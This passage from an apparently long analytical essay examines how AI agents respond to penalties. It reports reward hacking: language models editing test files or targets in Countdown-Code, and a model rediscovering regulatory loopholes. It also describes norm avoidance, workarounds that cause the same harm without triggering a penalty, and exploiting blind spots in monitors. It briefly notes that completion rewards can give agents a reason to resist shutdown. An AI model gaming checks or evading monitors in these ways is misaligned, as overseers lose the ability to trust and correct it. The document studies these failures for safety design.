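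The designer cannot remove the waste by choosing a better λ, because the same trigger applies on an ordinary day and on the morning of the furniture. On an ordinary day, λ has to be above 20 to make the robot take the detour. The same detour is available on the morning of the furniture, so any λ above 20 also makes the robot avoid the penalty when the penalised action would be harmless, either by taking the detour or by doing something that loses less reward.

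The cap also applies only to losses included in the agent's reward. While the robot waited, somebody had to put down a desk to close and reopen a door. The robot would have waited even if this had held up the staff for an hour.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

Some researchers have tried to avoid listing harmful actions one by one. They instead penalise the agent for any change it makes to its surroundings. At each step the agent receives

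r − β · d(s, s′)

where r is the task reward, s is the current state, s′ is a state chosen for comparison, d measures the difference between them, and β sets the size of the penalty, as λ does elsewhere. The difficulty is that tasks also change the world, and the penalty applies to those changes as well.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates the problem in a small simulated room. A conveyor belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase will fall and break. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the run lasts 20 steps. The obvious choice is to penalise differences from the state the room would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The vase would have broken in that case, so an agent that rescues it incurs a penalty at every later step. The agent can end these penalties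 by collecting its 50 and then putting the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

Under the avoidance-cost rule, the size of the penalty does not matter here. The agent lost no reward by moving and had no more task reward to earn, so its avoidance cost was zero and any positive penalty made offsetting worthwhile. The agent's reward did not count the designer's loss of the vase. The researchers tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 for each type of penalty and kept the best. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is a broken vase, agents under several of the penalties still scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98.

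The outcome also depended on how the penalty measured differences. One measure was based on which states the agent could still reach, and how quickly. After a rescue, the agent could still reach a state with a broken vase, but only after a few steps, so the rescue counted as a small loss. When the researchers ignored delays and counted only states the agent could no longer reach, the rescue incurred no penalty and the agent then left the vase alone. Offsetting returned if the measure also penalised gains, such as the ability to reach states with an intact vase.

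Comparing the present with the starting state also protected the vase, since the vase was whole at the start. But in another test, the belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry diner. With this comparison, the agent took the sushi off the belt under two of the three kinds of penalty, because the diner eating it would have counted as a change from the starting state.

The *stepwise* comparison removed the incentive in every version of the vase test. It compares the current state with the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing on its *last move only*. Lifting the vase off the belt then incurs one penalty, at the moment the agent earns the reward. From the next step on, the vase would stay safe if the agent did nothing, so a safe vase no longer counts as a difference and the agent gains nothing by putting it back. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks some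 time after the agent puts it on a belt, the penalty also uses a simulation of what would happen next if the agent did nothing more.

### Problems with the stepwise comparison

Two years later, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), by much the same team, argued against the stepwise comparison. In its example, an agent has to go to a shop. It opens the front door, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase indoors. The simulation predicts the broken vase as soon as the door opens, so the agent incurs the penalty at once. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, and closing the door does not reduce the agent's penalty. In terms of the avoidance-cost rule, p − q is zero, so even a one-step precaution is not worthwhile. Closing the door is a desirable form of offsetting, but the stepwise comparison removes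 the incentive for desirable and undesirable offsetting alike.

The 2020 paper therefore recommends returning to a comparison with an agent that has done nothing since the start, and rewarding every state in which the task is complete. In the vase test, the agent would receive a reward at each step while the vase was intact. It would then lose reward by breaking the vase to avoid the penalty, and if the reward were large enough, it would do better not to offset.

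Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, objected that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also lead the agent to ignore real harms in the states where the task is complete. Such a reward also gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off, because it keeps receiving reward after the task is complete. Some tasks, such as keeping a factory running, have no moment of completion. Lindner and colleagues concluded that offsetting was still an unsolved problem. They suggested that an agent should be free to undo the effects of how it reaches its goal, such as a door left open, but should not undo the consequences of achieving the goal. With a causal model of the environment, a designer could work out which states follow from the goal and protect them. This, too, works only for tasks with a definite goal.

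Most penalties on a named class of actions do not need a comparison state, but the vase example still illustrates a general danger. If the outcome the designer wanted triggers the penalty, the agent's easiest way to avoid the penalty may be to undo its own work.

### Bricked-up windows

People also spend resources to avoid charges, and records of the British window tax show how they did it. Introduced in 1696 and repealed in 1851, it was meant to tax property, using the number of windows as a rough guide to a house's value. Between 1747 and 1757, a house with nine windows or fewer owed no tax, while a house with 10 to 14 owed 6 pence for every window. The tenth window therefore added 60 pence, or 5 shillings, to the bill, which was more than 1% of an average yearly income.

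Oates and Schwab (2015), in *The Window Tax*, collected records of 496 houses from those years, most of them in the market town of Ludlow. Of these houses, 18.8% had exactly nine windows, while 4.2% had eight and 4.2% had ten. There was another peak at 14 windows, just below the next rise in the rate. In 1761 Parliament extended the tax to houses with eight or nine windows. In a second sample, from 1761 to 1765, 27.4% of houses had exactly seven windows, compared with 3.0% in the first. The samples come from different parts of England, but regional taste is unlikely to explain why the peak moved with the threshold.

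Under the avoidance-cost rule, a household should brick up its tenth window if it values that window at less than 5 shillings a year. The household then loses the light but owes no window tax, so the government gains nothing. Oates and Schwab simulated 1,000 households and roughly estimated this kind of waste at 13.4% of the tax collected. For households that had reduced their windows to just below a threshold, the estimate was 62% of the tax they paid.

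The people who decided to block up windows were not always the ones harmed. In city tenements the landlord owed the tax, and the tenants lived without light or fresh air. A doctor traced a 1781 typhus epidemic in Carlisle, which killed 52 people, to a house where six poor families lived behind bricked-up windows. One reviewer doubted the doctor's diagnosis, but Parliament eventually accepted that the tax damaged public health.

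Stricter enforcement may have added to the waste. Many households used to board up windows only until the collector had gone. In 1747 Parliament introduced a fine of 20 shillings for each blocked window that a household reopened without notice. Evasion apparently fell, but anyone who still wanted to avoid the tax now had to live without the window all year. The tax also applied on technicalities, and in 1848 a Cambridge professor paid it on a hole in the wall of his coal cellar.

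The analogy with the window tax fails in one important respect, because the government wanted people to pay. Windows did no harm, so bricking one up benefited nobody outside the house. A designer gains nothing when a robot incurs a penalty and wants it to avoid real violations, so avoidance is pure waste only when the violation is technical. The window tax also jumped at certain thresholds, whereas a fixed penalty adds the same amount for every violation. Householders could petition Parliament about the tax, but a robot that waits 12 steps at a door doesn't complain, so its designer has to look for the waste.

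### Sparing the harmless cases

The most direct remedy is to narrow what triggers the penalty. If the penalty did not apply to doors with a member of staff standing beside them, the robot would walk through and earn 90, whatever the size of the penalty.

OpenAI made a change of this kind when it trained GPT-5. Its earlier models had learned to refuse requests that looked malicious, so the wording of a question could matter more than the content of the answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material. The o3 model answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. OpenAI based the new training on the content of the answer instead. GPT-5 can now give a general overview of how car thieves work, for example,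 because that gives a thief little practical help.

The new training also makes the penalty depend on how serious a violation is. Each answer receives a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is h × s. Suppose a general answer is perfectly safe and has an h of 0.6, so it earns 0.6. A more detailed answer with an h of 0.9 earns 0.72 if it breaks the policy slightly and has an s of 0.8, but only 0.45 if its s is 0.5. Under a scaled penalty, a small violation can therefore still increase the reward if it makes the answer helpful enough.

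Yuan and colleagues compared the old and new safety training on two otherwise matched models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. With the new method, answers were safer when a request could serve good or bad ends, and about as safe otherwise. The remaining failures were also less severe, and the model was more helpful. Since the new method changed both the trigger and the scale of the penalty, the comparison does not show how much each change contributed.

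Scaling a penalty to the wrong quantity can cause harm as well as wasted performance. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and incurs a penalty for each kilogram of waste it releases. One reaction might release 100 kilograms of harmless oxygen and another 10 kilograms of poison. The system would choose the poison because it incurs a smaller penalty. A larger λ would strengthen this preference until the plant shut down. Scaling the penalty to toxicity would solve the problem if the designer knew how toxic each product was.

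A designer can also write exceptions. In *Worrying about the Vase*, TurnTrout (the online name of the Turner who later argued that reward builds habits) took this to its limit by penalising every change except those on a list, called a *whitelist*. In 100 randomly generated rooms, an ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases, while an agent with a whitelist broke none and reached its goal every time. According to TurnTrout, a gap in the list leads to missed opportunities, not unsafe behaviour. The agent can therefore be penalised on a technicality, for any harmless change that nobody thought to list. If the list is too generous, agents can exploit the exceptions.

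Finally, the agent could ask for permission. TurnTrout suggests that an agent might notice that one forbidden change is blocking many good plans, and propose adding it to the list of allowed changes. Lindner and colleagues would treat a high penalty as a signal to consult the designer. Suppose the robot can ask the person at the door to waive the penalty, and asking takes two steps. It earns 88 if the answer is yes, and 76 if the answer is no and it has to wait. Asking is better than waiting without asking if the chance of a yes is more than one in six.

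This robot benefits from getting permission, however, so it might learn to ask whoever is easiest to persuade. TurnTrout therefore wants the agent to be indifferent to whether it gets permission. But an agent that gains nothing from permission has no reason to spend two steps asking for it, so the designer would have to require the agent to ask or reward asking separately. Each request also takes up somebody's time, and a robot that asked at every door would be worse than one that sometimes waited.

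### In defence of crude rules

All of these remedies need more information or judgement than the original rule. A crude rule is often easier to check. People hated the earlier tax on hearths partly because inspectors had to come indoors to count them. Inspectors could count windows from the street, although disputes over what counted as a window continued until the window tax ended.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, makes a similar case for clear rules. People can see in advance what a rule requires and can more easily tell when a model breaks it. Rules also don't depend on trusting the model's good sense, and they make it harder to manipulate. For example, if the robot at the door may pass without a badge whenever passing is harmless, anyone who wants it to pass only has to convince it that there is no danger. Convincing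 it of that makes no difference if the rule is never to pass without a badge.

But rules can lead to bad results in situations nobody foresaw, and Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate judgement, though it keeps absolute rules for a few especially high-stakes behaviours. It also worries about what a model learns from following a rule where the rule serves no purpose. A model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this does not help the person, might come to care more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. This is Anthropic's current understanding, not an experimental result. If it is right, the damage in a trained network can exceed the smallest loss needed to avoid the penalty, because the habit can spread to situations where no penalty would ever have applied.

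The fire door example shows why high stakes favour the crude rule. Suppose the robot finds the door propped open and attended on 20 runs in 100, and using the door on any of the other 80 does 35 units of harm. With λ at 50, the robot gives up 20 units on each of those 80 runs to prevent 35 units of harm, for a net gain of 1,200. On the 20 harmless runs it loses 12 units each, or 240 in total. The crude rule therefore gains 960 units overall, and it would remain worthwhile until harmless cases made up about 56% of all runs.

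A perfect narrower trigger would save the 240, but a real one will sometimes classify a dangerous doorway as harmless. Each time it does, the robot gains 20 and does 35 units of harm. The narrower trigger is still better than the crude rule if it errs on fewer than 20% of the dangerous runs. If each opening did 1,000 units of harm, the limit would be about 0.3%, which few detectors could guarantee. Both limits assume that the errors happen at random, but a robot that gains 20 from each error has a reason to seek them out.

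## Causing the same harm without triggering the penalty

An agent can also avoid a penalty by causing the same harm in a way that the trigger does not cover. The trigger in these cases works exactly as the designer wrote it, unlike the faulty detectors discussed in a later section.

Suppose the fire door is shut on an ordinary day, and the original sensor penalises the robot whenever the door opens while the robot is within two metres. A cleaning machine nearby accepts requests from other machines. The robot can stop three metres away, ask the machine to open the door and hold it, and then drive through. This takes 8 extra steps. Each opening does 35 units of harm, whoever opens the door.

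| Plan | Task reward | Return with λ = 5 | Return with λ = 50 | Return with λ = 5,000 | Task reward minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | 90 | 85 | 40 | −4,910 | 55 |
| Ask the machine to open it | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 47 |
| Take the detour | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

With any penalty above 8, the robot asks the cleaning machine. Raising the penalty further changes nothing, because this plan never sets off the sensor. Without the machine, a penalty of 21 would have made the robot take the detour, but now no penalty will. The building manager is worse off than with no penalty, since the harm is the same and the delivery takes 8 steps longer.

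In general, suppose a workaround does as much harm as the penalised action, never fires the trigger and reduces task reward by w. The agent uses it if w is less than both λ and the instrumental value of the class, which for the robot is 20. The earlier proof that a larger penalty never leads to more violations still holds, but only for violations that fire the trigger. If the cleaning machine held the door open for longer and let 60 units of harm happen instead of 35, raising λ from 5 to 50 would increase the harm.

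The designer's records would show no penalties and a task reward of 82. But the best plan the designer knows of that keeps the door shut earns only 70, so the robot must be doing something the designer did not think of. It may have found a new corridor, but the designer should check.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

If the designers penalise requests to cleaning machines as well, the robot might ask a passing member of staff instead. In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that such fixes tend to fail repeatedly. When programmers penalise an agent's preferred plan, the next-best plan is often very similar, because whatever made the first plan attractive also makes similar plans attractive.

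Yudkowsky illustrates this with an imaginary AI that tries to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out their rubbish. When its programmers give it more computing power, it starts planning to give people heroin. They subtract 100 from its score for doing that, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the list of prohibited substances, so it looks for a new drug that isn't listed. When they penalise it for forcing any mind-altering drug on anyone, it plans to build a separate machine to do so. They extend the penalty to such machines, and it plans to pay people to do it instead. They then penalise all involuntary drugging for happiness, taking care that this doesn't lead the AI to close psychiatric hospitals, and it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily.

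The programmers penalise persuasion too, and the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish. This seems to work until the AI becomes too capable for anyone to edit it against its will. It then thinks of altering people's brains to produce extreme levels of natural opiates, and no penalty covers this.

According to Yudkowsky, this pattern is foreseeable under three conditions:

- **The agent searches for ways to reach a goal.** It may choose actions for their consequences, or it may use some other search that can find a similar plan when the programmers block the original.
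- **The options are too varied for anyone to list.** In noughts and crosses, a designer can ban the centre square and check every other square to be sure that none is a near-equivalent. Nobody can do this for every way of drugging a person.
- **The designer cannot specify exactly what is valuable.** Chess has far too many positions to list, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its programmers do not need an endless series of patches to say which positions are good.

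The problem returns when the agent gains new options, because the programmers tested each patch only against the plans available at the time. The agent will switch to a new plan if it avoids every penalty and earns a higher task reward than the current choice. Good behaviour before the new options appeared is therefore weak evidence about behaviour afterwards. The new options need not come from greater intelligence. A penalty of 50 on opening the fire door worked until somebody bought a cleaning machine, which gave the agent another way to cause the same harm.

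Yudkowsky also explains why the missing rule seems easier to write than it is. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated boundary. Likewise, "make people happy, but not in a bad way" sounds simple only because people already know what they count as bad. He concludes that advanced AI should choose from approved categories of plans rather than from every conceivable plan that isn't banned. He grants that people might survive the repeated patching if the AI always checked new kinds of plan with them and let them correct it, but he would not want to rely on that.

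### Are such designs unworkable anyway?

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that he agreed with the basic argument but took it as a reason to reject the whole approach. He thought a system that maximises a goal and excludes bad solutions with ad hoc penalties looked "totally doomed". He also thought people were unlikely ever to build one, because reasonable researchers would work on designs that might work. He suggested that when other AI researchers dismiss the problem, they may just mean that advanced systems will not pursue explicitly written goals.

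Yudkowsky found it hard to say exactly where he and Christiano disagreed, but his best guess was that it was over whether advanced agents will choose actions for their consequences, or maximise anything at all over a rich set of options. Yudkowsky expected that they would. He thought Christiano would cite *approval agents*, which take whatever action an overseer would rate most highly, as an exception. Yudkowsky bet that these would also turn out to be maximisers once somebody worked out the design in detail.

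Developers now penalise particular classes of action, as Li and Shi did with destructive commands, though mostly to train networks rather than to define a planner's permanent goal. Christiano may therefore be right that nobody will deploy a powerful planner with a patched goal. But training is itself a search for whatever earns reward, so it meets Yudkowsky's condition about search.

A recent experiment comes close to Yudkowsky's story. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated systems of rules. They based 32 of these on real regulations with loopholes that the authorities later closed, including a US rule on share trading by company insiders. They restored the loopholes, then trained a language model to propose plans that scored well in the simulation, without asking it to look for loopholes. Whenever a plan exploited one, the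 procedure wrote a patch in plain English and showed it to the model. Plans that violated a patch earned no reward.

The trained model rediscovered 61% of the historical loopholes. Three methods that searched without training the model found between 43% and 54%. After the patches, the model moved on to loopholes that were harder to detect, so the process did not reach a stable end. Liu and colleagues also report that larger penalties slowed this search but did not stop it.

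The experiment shows that training can find workarounds where they exist. It doesn't show how often they exist in practice, because the researchers chose or built every system to contain at least one loophole. The reward also favoured plans that beat the best score so far, which always encouraged the model to look for new ones.

### When a penalised class generalises

Workarounds are much less of a problem if the designer can check for the harm itself. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave language models an arithmetic puzzle in two files, one with the numbers and the target and the other with a test of the answer. A model could solve the puzzle or cheat by editing either file.

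Two of the trained models cheated in different ways. When each gave its single most likely answer, a model with seven billion parameters cheated on 96% of puzzles, always by changing the test file. A model with three billion parameters cheated on 61% by changing the target to match a sum it could do, and never changed the test file. A penalty for editing the test file would have covered all of the larger model's cheating and none of the smaller one's. A program can easily check whether an answer solves the original puzzle, so a penalty for passing the test without solving the puzzle would cover both methods and any others the models might find.

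Few harms are this easy to check, so a designer may have to hope that a trained network learns a broader lesson than the rule it was trained on. Khalifa and colleagues found some evidence of this. When they penalised detected cheating during training, the rate of cheating fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, and from 14% to 3% on LeetCodeDataset. In an earlier section, the spread of suppression kept agents from using ladders and doors, but here it can be an advantage. A planner would not generalise in this way, because it avoids only what the trigger covers.

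*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* proposes using this kind of learning. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its designer forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, then a red one, and the designer adds a rule each time. The post suggests that the robot should treat these rules as examples and infer the general rule that it should not break vases. The post also asks whether an AI could learn from rules about vases, cats and paintings that it should not imprison small children. The post's author later wrote that they no longer really agreed with it.

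Commenters on the post disagreed about how far such learning would go. One pointed out that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and that "do not break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that this helps only if the rule the designer wants is the simpler one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be the simplest explanation of its rewards. The same problem arises with the robot at the fire door, because "do not set off the sensor" fits its penalties at least as well as "keep fire doors shut".

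Generalisation also stops working once training rewards the workaround. If the robot asks the cleaning machine during training and earns 82, it will become more likely to ask again, however closely this resembles opening the door. Generalisation is therefore most useful for workarounds that the network first encounters after training. If training continues, or if the agent plans, the designer still has to find the workarounds and extend the penalty to them.

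### Rules with exceptions

An agent may also get round a rule by making one of its exceptions apply. Under the badge rule at the propped-open door, for example, the robot could report an imaginary fault in the corridor beyond, wait for a technician to open the door with a badge and follow the technician through. In *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025) use the term *norm avoidance* for this kind of behaviour, in which the agent keeps to the wording of a norm, or rule, but defeats its purpose.

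Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, gives an example from Pac-Man. The agent must not eat ghosts, but it may eat an orange ghost in self-defence when it is next to one. Eating ghosts still earns points, so the agent has a reason to move next to orange ghosts.

An earlier experiment with a different exception shows a similar incentive. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022), Neufeld and three co-authors used a program to block any move that would eat a ghost, unless Pac-Man had no permitted move left. Under this rule the agent ate about 43 ghosts in 1,000 games. The researchers then let Pac-Man eat freely for the rest of a game once it had eaten one ghost. The agent ate 97 ghosts, of which only 55 counted as violations. The researchers concluded that the extra points had taught the agent to get itself trapped more often.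 The rise in violations from 43 to 55 is small enough to be chance, but the other 42 ghosts were eaten as a direct result of the exception.

In Alcaraz's terms, an event *defeats* a norm if it makes an exception apply. An action is norm avoidant if it does what a defeated norm would have forbidden and the agent has neither of two excuses. The first is that something other than the agent defeated the norm, and the agent cannot reach its goal while complying with the norm. The second is that the agent defeated the norm while pursuing a goal by fully compliant means, and every compliant way to reach that goal would also have defeated the norm. As worded, the definition seems to require both excuses together, but in the test cases either one is enough.

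The definition depends on who is responsible for defeating the norm. During training, the agent learns an estimate Q_D(s, a, n) for each state s, action a and norm n. In effect, this is minus the probability that the norm will be defeated if the agent takes that action and then does its best to keep the norm in force. The agent is responsible if some other available action x would have been better in this respect:

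Q_D(s, x, n) > Q_D(s, a, n)

Suppose a technician will open the door with probability 0.9 if the robot reports a fault, and 0.2 if it does not. The estimates are −0.9 and −0.2, so a robot that reports a fault is responsible, even if the fault is real, because the test compares probabilities, not motives. An agent that brings about an exception for a good reason therefore needs an excuse.

Alcaraz tested three methods on six cases. All three rank the agent's aims in strict order of priority. *Lex* first minimises outright violations, then minimises breaches of norms that the agent itself defeated, and then maximises reward. *Lex-C* adds two aims before reward, first reaching as many goals as possible and then complying even with norms that something else defeated. *Lex-O* also excuses an agent that defeated a norm on the best compliant route to another goal. The table compares the three methods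 with a policy that only maximises reward.

| Case | Correct behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car may use the pavement only if the road is blocked. It is blocked, and there is no other route. | Use the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The road is blocked, but there is a longer legal route. | Take the longer route | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| An energy system may buy from the national grid only if it has used less than the best amount from a shared supply. | Use the best amount and do not buy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
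| The same system can use less in order to share energy with neighbours. | Share, then buy | No | No | No | Yes |
| A tram may speed only if it is late. It could wait for more passengers and then speed. | Leave on time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The tram is at a busy stop, where serving more passengers is a separate goal. | Wait, then keep to the limit and shorten the next stop | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

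The reward-only policy was correct in one case, and the three methods were correct in four, five and six cases respectively. Lex fails on the blocked road because the car did not cause the blockage, so nothing in its priorities favours the longer route. Alcaraz accepts that people may disagree about whether the energy system should buy after sharing, and suggests Lex-C for those who think it should not.

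These worlds have at most nine states, and every action has one certain result. Alcaraz built them from the same distinctions as the definition, so they mainly test whether the methods implement it. The reward-only policy is a weak comparison because it has no penalty and breaks the rule in three of the six cases. An agent with a large penalty for violations would have been a more useful comparison. In the third case, it would presumably have used slightly less energy than it should so that it could buy more, which is the behaviour the methods are meant to prevent. All three methods also need a signal that shows when a norm has been defeated, and Lex-C and Lex-O need a label for every goal as well. A designer may not be able to supply these in a real building.

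### Getting others to do it

Alcaraz leaves open what to do about agents that defeat each other's norms. Suppose a robot may open the fire door to free another robot that is stuck behind it. Two robots could then take turns getting stuck without either one defeating the norm that applied to its own actions.

The cleaning machine is a simpler case. A rule against opening the door does not stop the robot from getting somebody else to open it, and the penalty makes this service valuable. If the machine answered at once but its owner charged a fee, a robot with a penalty of 50 would pay up to 20, the difference between the door route and the detour. At a fee of 19, the robot would earn 71 and the door would still open, so the penalty would move money to the machine's owner without preventing any harm.

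The designer could instead penalise the robot for every opening it causes. With λ at 50, asking the machine would earn only 32, and the robot would take the detour. But an ordinary delivery can also cause an opening, since a person who receives a heavy parcel may go through a fire door to fetch a trolley. If λ were 100, the robot would refuse any delivery with more than a 70% chance of causing an opening, because the expected penalty would exceed the 70 that the detour earns. The robot would also need to predict what everyone it dealt with would do next.

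A rule about causes also makes the robot easier to threaten. Somebody could threaten to open the door ten times unless the robot handed over its parcel. If the rule counted those openings as caused by the robot's refusal, refusing would lead to 500 in penalties with λ at 50, and the robot would give up the parcel. Under the original rule, the threat would have no effect. A broader rule, against every opening that the robot could have prevented, would give it a reason to block the doorway, which could trap people inside during a fire.

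A smaller change would penalise the robot for driving through any fire door that had been shut a minute earlier, whoever opened it. This covers the cleaning machine, the technician and the paid helper without requiring the robot to predict what recipients will do. It also penalises the robot when staff have just opened the door for their own reasons, which brings back some of the waste at the propped-open door. It does not cover the case where the robot stays behind and has the cleaning machine carry the parcel through.

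### Is an AI that follows rules safe?

Philosophers call a moral theory *deontological* if it judges actions mainly by their kind, such as lying or killing, and not by their overall results. An AI with such a morality might seem safe, because many of these theories include strong rules against harming people. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that it might not be. A draft that D'Alessandro posted in 2023 had the title *Is Deontological AI Safe?*

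His main argument starts from the common view that causing a harm is much worse than causing an equal benefit is good. A new person will experience both pain and pleasure, so having a child causes harms as well as benefits. If harmful acts are wrong unless their benefits vastly outweigh their harms, and the benefits of an ordinary life do not, then having children is wrong. An AI that accepted this reasoning might think it best for humanity to die out.

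Such an AI might only refuse to help people have children, but D'Alessandro describes two ways it could become dangerous while following its rules as it understood them. First, it might expect people to use it later to create enormous numbers of new beings, and harm people now to stop itself from committing what it saw as a much greater wrong. About 8 billion people are alive today, while estimates of future beings run to 10²³ or more. Second, it might persuade people to stop having children. Most rules against violence and coercion permit persuasion, and the AI might need to convince only a small group of leaders. D'Alessandro adds that very skilful persuasion is hard to distinguish clearly from manipulation.

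In the persuasion case, the AI also works around the rule, by bringing about an outcome through a permitted method. The case of the AI's own future acts depends on whether it tries to minimise its total number of violations, as it would under a penalty. A planner that maximises J − λN would open the fire door once today to avoid having to open it five times tomorrow. An agent that refused to open the door at each decision, whatever it expected to do later, would keep it shut today.

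D'Alessandro considers adding safety rules that take priority over everything else. He objects that they might conflict with the AI's other duties, and that absolute bans are hard to apply when almost every action carries some risk. He also considers giving harms only twice the weight of benefits, but the closer the two weights become, the more the theory resembles one that judges actions by their results. People who found that their moral theory recommended extinction would usually take this as evidence against the theory. D'Alessandro thinks we cannot rely on an AI to do the same. His argument seems to depend most on this claim, which may be less true of language models because they learn from a great deal of human moral judgement. But *Normative conflicts and shallow AI alignment* partly supports his worry. It argues that language models cannot reliably recognise and resolve conflicts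 between norms, which makes them easier to manipulate, and that newer reasoning models still have this weakness.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes a more favourable view of rules. It argues that the safety of an AI that follows instructions will depend largely on its willingness to reject options for "rogue behavior", rather than on whether it cares about the same long-term results as people. It says this approach is closer to virtue or deontology and should tolerate more error. The proposal avoids much of D'Alessandro's argument, because an AI could reject such options without holding a complete moral theory or trying to minimise wrongdoing over the whole future. But the AI must recognise an option as rogue to reject it, and a good workaround may not look rogue.

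In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi raises this concern about OpenAI, which trains models to reason about written safety rules, a method called deliberative alignment. He fears that alignment will come to mean avoiding technical breaches of rules written in English, and he does not think that will work. An agent that understood why the fire door should stay shut would know that it doesn't matter which machine opens it. But the designer would then have to trust the agent to judge when smoke could spread, and a crude rule doesn't require that trust.

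## Penalties that depend on a fallible detector

When no simple test can recognise a penalised action, the designer must rely on a monitor that makes mistakes. Suppose the building has no door sensors, and after each run an image classifier uses camera footage to decide whether the robot opened a fire door. The classifier flags the run with probability p if the robot opened one, and wrongly flags it with probability q if the robot did not. Each flag subtracts λ from the robot's reward.

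### The break-even penalty when the monitor makes mistakes

On average, the door route now returns 90 − λp and the detour returns 70 − λq. The detour is better if λ(p − q) is more than 20. In general, for a plan with one penalised action,

break-even λ = instrumental value / (p − q)

With a perfect monitor, p is 1 and q is 0, so the break-even penalty is 20, as before. Missed violations raise it because the robot sometimes uses the door without being penalised. False flags also raise it because they reduce the return of the detour.

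| p | q | Break-even penalty | Penalties that make the detour best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | Above 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 25 | 25 to 700 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 100 | 100 to 175 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 200 | None |

The upper limits exist because the robot can stay in its charging bay, where it earns nothing and, in this example, never gets a flag. With a q of 0.1, the detour returns less than zero once λ is above 700. In the bottom row, the detour's return falls below zero at 140, before λ reaches 200, while the door route's return stays above zero until 150. The robot therefore uses the door at any penalty up to 150 and does nothing above that, so it falls into the inaction trap without ever taking the detour.

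A penalty can work only if the detour is still worth more than zero at the break-even point, which requires p/q to be greater than 90/70, or about 1.29. In the bottom row, p/q is only 1.2, so no penalty works.

The designer could fix that case by adding the average penalty from false flags back to the reward. If every delivery earns an extra λq, the detour returns 70 on average whatever the penalty, and the door route returns 90 − λ(p − q), so any λ above 200 makes the detour best. But the designer has to know q, and if the monitor makes more false flags on some jobs than on others, the robot will favour the jobs with fewer false flags.

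Errors also change the penalty needed to match the harm. If each opening does 35 units of harm, λ should be 35/(p − q), which is about 44 when p is 0.9 and q is 0.1. False flags then reduce the robot's reward by about 4.4 per delivery on average, so without compensation it would refuse harmless jobs worth less than that.

A monitor that checks every step gives longer plans more chances of a false flag. Suppose it catches 90% of door openings and wrongly flags any other step with probability f. The door route then gets 0.9 + 9f flags on average, and the detour gets 30f. If f is above about 3%, no size of penalty makes the detour the best choice, so even a monitor that judges 96% of ordinary steps correctly is too inaccurate.

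### The chance and the size of a punishment

Economists have long judged deterrence by both the chance of punishment and its size. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. An offender who cares only about the average outcome responds to the chance of conviction multiplied by the punishment, so halving the chance and doubling the fine leaves the deterrent unchanged. This is the reasoning behind the policy of high fines and few inspectors that Malik questioned. But Becker noted a widespread view that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment, which in his model means that they like risk.

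In his basic formula, only offenders are punished, so nothing corresponds to q. Otherwise the formula applies to a planner. If checking the camera footage accurately is expensive, the designer could check one run in ten at random and raise the penalty from 50 to 500. The planner would behave as before.

A learning agent might still use the door. The average penalty for using it is still 50, but the penalty now varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 150, which is more than the reward for a delivery. If the agent learns by comparing eight runs at a time, there is a 43% chance that the designer checks none of the eight, in which case training favours the door.

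### Errors that follow a pattern

The formulas above assume p is the same for every way of breaking the rule. Suppose instead that the building has ten fire doors and the camera at one is broken. The monitor catches every opening at the other nine, so it catches 90% in a test that uses each door equally often. A second monitor misses 10% of openings at random, though all its cameras work. Neither monitor raises false flags.

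With the second monitor, any penalty above about 22 makes the robot take the detour. With the broken camera, the robot looks for a route through the unwatched door. If that route takes 14 steps, it returns 86 at any penalty, so the robot uses it whenever λ is above 4. As with the cleaning machine, raising the penalty further does not change the robot's behaviour.

Average accuracy depends on the cases in the designer's test, but the agent chooses which cases occur afterwards. Every violation carries the same risk of being caught if the detector's errors are random, but when the errors follow a pattern, the agent can choose violations that are unlikely to be caught. A larger penalty increases the advantage of these violations over ones that are easier to detect. False flags that follow a pattern can also steer the agent away from permitted actions. If the classifier always mistakes one ordinary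 door for a fire door, the robot will avoid that door, even when the best compliant route goes through it.

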